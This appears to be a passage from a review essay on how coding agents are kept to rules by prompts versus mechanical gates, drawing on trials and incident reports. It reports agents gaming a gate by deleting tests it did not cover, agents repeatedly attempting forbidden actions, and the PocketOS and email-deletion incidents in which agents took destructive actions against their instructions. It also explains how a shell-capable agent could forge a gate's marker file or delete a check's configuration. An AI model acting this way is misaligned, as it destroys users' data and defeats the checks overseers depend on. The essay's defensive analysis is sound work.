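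The type of block also seems to matter. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents on locked-down computers, runs that hit the block on network access averaged 10.5 denials, while runs that lacked a required system privilege averaged 1.4. Part of that gap may come from ordinary software, since a program that fails to download a file often retries without any new decision by the model.

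In *Feedback That Backfires*, the repeat rate was 17 points lower when small models were told not to repeat failed calls, but the interval ran from −44 to +12, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly harmful. Deleting the failed call from the conversation didn't help, because the agent then arrived at the same call again. These calls had failed rather than been forbidden by a rule, but the result suggests that a refusal may have little effect on a model once the record of it is gone.

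Keeping a record can have the opposite effect. *Governed Individuation* (2026) gave agents a general principle drawn from the gate's past refusals, then tested them on new types of task where no gate had refused them before. Compared with agents that had no such memory, the share of forbidden proposals fell from 0.34 to 0.00 for a Mistral model, from 0.43 to 0.26 for a Qwen model and from 0.55 to 0.43 for a Phi model. This is the best evidence that refusals can change what a model attempts later. However, the change came from giving the agents the principle, and the Qwen and Phi models still proposed forbidden actions often enough to need the gate.

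The most direct way to test for a lasting effect is to switch the gate off without telling the agent, then count its attempts at forbidden actions both in the same conversation and in new ones. Agents that never had a gate would provide the comparison. Nobody appears to have published this test, so the claim that models learn to stop trying remains unproven.

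## Trials and reports from people who run coding agents

Some programmers who run coding agents have done their own experiments. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, Glenn Gillen describes running a few hundred agent sessions on five models from two companies, with and without an automatic check. He found that current models were good at following a rule he had stated explicitly. He had expected agents to forget written rules under pressure, so that only a failing check could hold them to a rule.

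The rule concerned a small Python service for handling orders. Its controllers decode web requests and format the replies, and its repository stores the data. Controllers must go through a middle layer to reach the repository, because using it directly mixes business rules and database queries into the code for web requests. A program can check this by reading which parts of the code import which others, so the rule is state-decidable.

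A current model followed the written rule in the instruction file, but a model from the previous generation broke it nearly every time with the same file in place. Gillen also found that the two companies' models responded very differently. A team that has tuned its instructions on one model therefore can't assume they will work after it switches to another, or after it moves routine work to an older and cheaper one. The failures would also have been easy to miss, because sessions in which a model broke rules still passed every functional test and ended with clean summaries.

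A few hundred sessions is a modest number for this many conditions. If 300 sessions were split evenly among five models, with and without the check, each combination would get 30. A model that kept the rule in all 30 could still break it in nearly 10% of sessions in longer use. The older model's near-total failure is far too large a difference to blame on chance. Good behaviour on a current model is less conclusive, since a busy team might run 30 sessions in a day.

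Gillen recommended both methods. He would write the rule down first, add a check for the boundaries that matter, and put a rule back into the instructions if its check keeps firing. Every line of an instruction file uses tokens on every request, whereas a check uses none until it runs. He also found that the rules agents break are usually ones nobody wrote down, a problem better wording can't solve.

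### Three places for the check

Gillen distinguishes a sensor, which finds a violation, from a gate, which blocks an action in response. He connects the same sensor to gates in three places.

A *stop hook* runs the check when the agent tries to end its turn and makes the agent keep working if the check fails. The agent gets the result while it is still working on the task, but the hook works only in a harness where someone has installed it. A *pre-commit hook* runs the check before Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, records a change. It applies to human programmers as well as agents, but Git has an option to skip it. *Continuous integration* (CI) runs the check on a server before anyone can merge the change into the shared code. An agent can't easily skip a check on a server it doesn't control, but its session may be over by the time the check runs. Gillen points out that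 a failed CI run blocks the merge but doesn't lead to a repair unless something passes the failure back to an agent.

He also gives the agent a fixed budget of repair attempts. S4U Methodology's *Appendix E Hooks*, part of the documentation for a way of working with Claude, describes a blocking stop hook that kept sessions from finishing and trapped them in loops. Its developers replaced the hook with one that only prints a reminder.

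All three gates miss whatever the sensor misses. Gillen's check reads import statements, so it can't detect connections the program makes while running, or bad business logic. An agent with shell access could also delete the check's configuration file, which would violate Schneider's condition that the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes an outage that a gate failed to prevent. He had spent three weeks building the gate for agents working on Zabriskie, an app for chatting during live concerts. Every change needed a permit, and every permit needed a proof file that pointed to passing tests. The agents met all these requirements, but during a concert every page of the app came up blank, because none of the tests checked whether a page would display. Undoing the change in the normal way meant passing the gate and the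 CI tests again, and Meiklejohn didn't have ten minutes to spare, so he bypassed them and restored an earlier version directly at his hosting provider.

### A limit on complexity

A second trial, *A cheap model with a hard gate beats a frontier model*, found that current models often broke written rules. It tested three sizes of Claude model in Claude Code. Its author makes a gate for coding agents and wanted to know whether a good prompt would do the same job.

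Each agent built a small calculator language over five rounds, adding features such as brackets and variables, and was told to ship the same day. The main rule was that no function could have a *cyclomatic complexity* above 8. This score counts the independent paths through a function, so a function with no branches scores 1 and each "if" adds 1. With the gate on, a program checked the code after each round and sent the agent back to fix any violation. The table shows the share of rounds that ended with a function over the limit, from 30 rounds per condition.

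| Model | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gate | Cost per round with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% | 3% | $0.21 |
| Sonnet | 47% | 3% | $0.20 |
| Opus | 27% | 0% | $0.46 |

Telling the model to reread its code against the rules before finishing cut Opus's rate from 27% to 10% but left Sonnet's at 47%. A vague request for clean, maintainable code worked no better than making no such request.

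The near-zero rates with the gate are partly built in, because the tool that blocked the agents also did the scoring. Hidden tests of whether the calculator still worked are more informative. Sonnet passed all of them with the gate on, but under the same gate the pass rate of Haiku, the weaker model, dropped to 90%, apparently because it broke features while splitting up functions to satisfy the gate. Haiku also needed 24 extra attempts, which made it slightly more expensive than Sonnet.

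The agents also found a gap in the gate. In some rounds, the agents had an incentive to delete slow tests. The gate blocked a deletion only when it removed the last test in a file, so agents that deleted other tests still passed the gate. The author has since tightened the check but has not yet tried the new version on live agents.

The 30 rounds per condition are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials, because each round built on the code from the one before. A bad function from round two could still be there in round five. Only the six repetitions are independent, and they all used the same task. The small sample made the first run misleading. Opus broke the limit in none of ten rounds with the rules in its prompt, and the author concluded that the gate was worthless, as the criterion set in advance required. In a repeat with the same prompt, Opus broke the limit in four of ten rounds.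 If the true rate is 27%, ten clean rounds would happen about 4% of the time even if rounds were independent, and more often if violations cluster.

Opus's 27% seems to conflict with Gillen's finding that current models mostly obey, but the models, tasks and rules differ. An agent can follow "do not import the repository here" by making one choice, whereas a complexity limit requires it to keep count of the branches as a function grows. In Vasileva's writing tests, models were much better at following rules that needed a single choice than rules that needed a running count. If the same holds for code, both findings could be correct for the rules they concern.

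### Claims for gates in the prompt

Vincent, whose distinction between rules, gates and hooks appeared in the first section, makes a stronger claim than Gillen. He believes that rewriting a rule as a gate, with a condition the agent can check, sharply reduces many kinds of misbehaviour. He gives a before-and-after example but no counts of how often agents misbehaved.

The idea is plausible. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one sentence with a clear condition greatly changed how two agents handled outdated instructions. But they compared that sentence with no sentence, not with a looser version of the same rule. Testing Vincent's claim would require giving several models the same instruction, worded once as a rule and once as a gate, and using the logs to count how often each agent searched the web before making a claim.

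The developer of a system prompt built around an "R0 pause" reports that it had the same effect on models from several vendors in more than 500 working sessions. The prompt tells the model to discard its first impulse before it answers, then check its plan for mistakes, side effects, unrequested work and unnecessary complexity. The developer describes these results as informal observations, not a benchmark, and plans to sell products based on the method.

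The proposed mechanism is doubtful. According to the developer, the pause happens before the first word, within a single pass through the model, but at that point the model has no draft to discard. It produces one token at a time, and an instruction to think again gives it more computation only if it writes something down first, as reasoning models do. Every system prompt, even a one-line request to be brief, also acts before the first word, so the timing isn't distinctive.

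The instruction "Discard your first impulse" is also not a hard gate, because neither the model nor a program can check whether the model has followed it. The check for unrequested work is more promising. In the developer's example, a request to change a single number produced a 47-line patch, and a program could count those lines and refuse the patch.

The developer's main argument is that a placebo, or prompting that is merely good, could not explain the same change in models with different designs and training. These models share little except the ability to follow instructions. But that ability is all that good prompting needs. A plain request to change only what the user asked for should also work on any model that follows instructions. Agreement between models is therefore what we'd expect whether or not the pause does anything special. In terms of odds,

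odds after = odds before × P(agreement if the pause matters) / P(agreement if it is just good prompting).

If both probabilities are 0.9, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Agreement across models doesn't rule out a placebo effect either, because the same developer wrote the prompt and judged every session. A tendency to see improvement would affect the verdict on every model. Similarly, adding more hospitals to a drug trial with no control group would not rule out a placebo effect, because the new patients would also know they had taken the drug.

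A useful test would compare the full prompt with three alternatives: no added prompt, one plain sentence about staying within the request, and an equally long prompt without the pause. The scorers should not know which prompt produced each result. The plain sentence could plausibly match or outperform the full prompt, since plain instructions worked better than more elaborate ones on Gemini in both Shah's and Keough's tests.

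### Rules that agents skipped or never received

Cheezy World's *Prose-Only Enforcement Is Unreliable. Mechanical Gating Works* describes how the developer of Stride, a task board with plugins for the main coding agents, lost faith in written instructions. The plugins contain seven instruction files. Agents are supposed to open the main workflow file first, which directs them to the other six as needed. Instead, they kept going straight to the file about claiming tasks and skipping the preparation. Larger warnings in the text made no difference. The developer then added a hook that blocks the other six files from loading until the workflow has started.

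The agents seem to have followed the instructions in the order they read them rather than ignored the word "mandatory", but the instructions were in the wrong order. The warning at the top of the claiming file required the agent to open that file before claiming a task, and the agent had done so. The note about starting the workflow came two paragraphs later, and the agent had already claimed the task by then.

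In the latest versions of the plugins, the developer added the hook and made two changes to the text. Each of the six files now opens with a notice telling the agent to stop and go to the workflow, and new descriptions make agents less likely to pick the wrong file. The text changes might have fixed much of the problem without the hook, but the account gives no counts that would show how much each change helped.

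The hook is a real enforcement gate, but the developer's claim that it makes bypassing impossible is too strong. It blocks the agent if a marker file created by the workflow is missing or more than four hours old. An agent with shell access could create that file itself. Users can also switch the gate off with a setting that the developer included for people who need to override it.

Sometimes the agent never receives the rule. Sarajčić (2026), in *Check what your agent actually receives*, describes an audit of 31 rules that a team had written for its coding agents over about a year. Only one of the rules was reaching the model.

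The rules had reached the agents in two ways. One broke when a rewritten program began starting agents without their role names, which the software needed to find most of the rules. The other had failed in May, when a formatting tool put a stray backslash into a file path. Neither fault produced an error. The team's automatic check on its instruction files only compared two files with each other, and neither was loading.

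Sarajčić observes that a model that never received a rule looks from the outside just like one that is ignoring it. This could also explain many complaints about disobedient agents, and people can easily check by reading the exact text sent to the model. An enforcement gate can be missing too, if nobody has installed the hook in a new harness, but a developer can find that out in a minute by attempting a forbidden call and seeing whether the harness refuses it.

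### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted both with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

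In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane (2026), reports that when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the specific safety rules it had broken. The list suggests that the rules were available to the model when it wrote its answer. It is much weaker evidence of why the model made the call, because a model asked to explain a disaster will usually give a plausible explanation, whatever the cause.

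Other things went wrong besides the disobeyed rule. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* stresses that the provider's software wiped all the backups after the main database was deleted. Crane blames failures at both vendors. If the provider had not allowed a single call to delete both a database and its backups, the company would have kept its backups, whatever the model or prompt.

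*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) pairs this case with one from February, when an agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, even though she had told it to stop. Lambert argues that a model cannot be its own guardrail, and describes the gate he built for his personal assistant. The harness treats any tool as able to change data unless it is labelled read-only, and holds each call to such a tool until Lambert approves it on his phone. The approval covers only that exact call and expires after ten minutes.

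Lambert says that this kind of control would have prevented both incidents. It probably would have, as long as the agents had no other route to the data and the users read each request before approving it. The drawback is that his assistant can't make changes in the background, because it needs his permission to change anything.

A single well-documented incident refutes the claim that a written rule always holds. It doesn't show how often rules fail, because nobody reports the sessions in which an agent left the database alone. Incident counts are even less reliable for comparing models, because they also depend on how much each model is used. Suppose one model deletes a database in 1 of every 100,000 risky sessions and a second does so in 1 of every 10,000. If people run a million such sessions with the first model and 10,000 with the second, the first will cause about ten deletions and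 the second about one, so most of the reports would be about the safer model.
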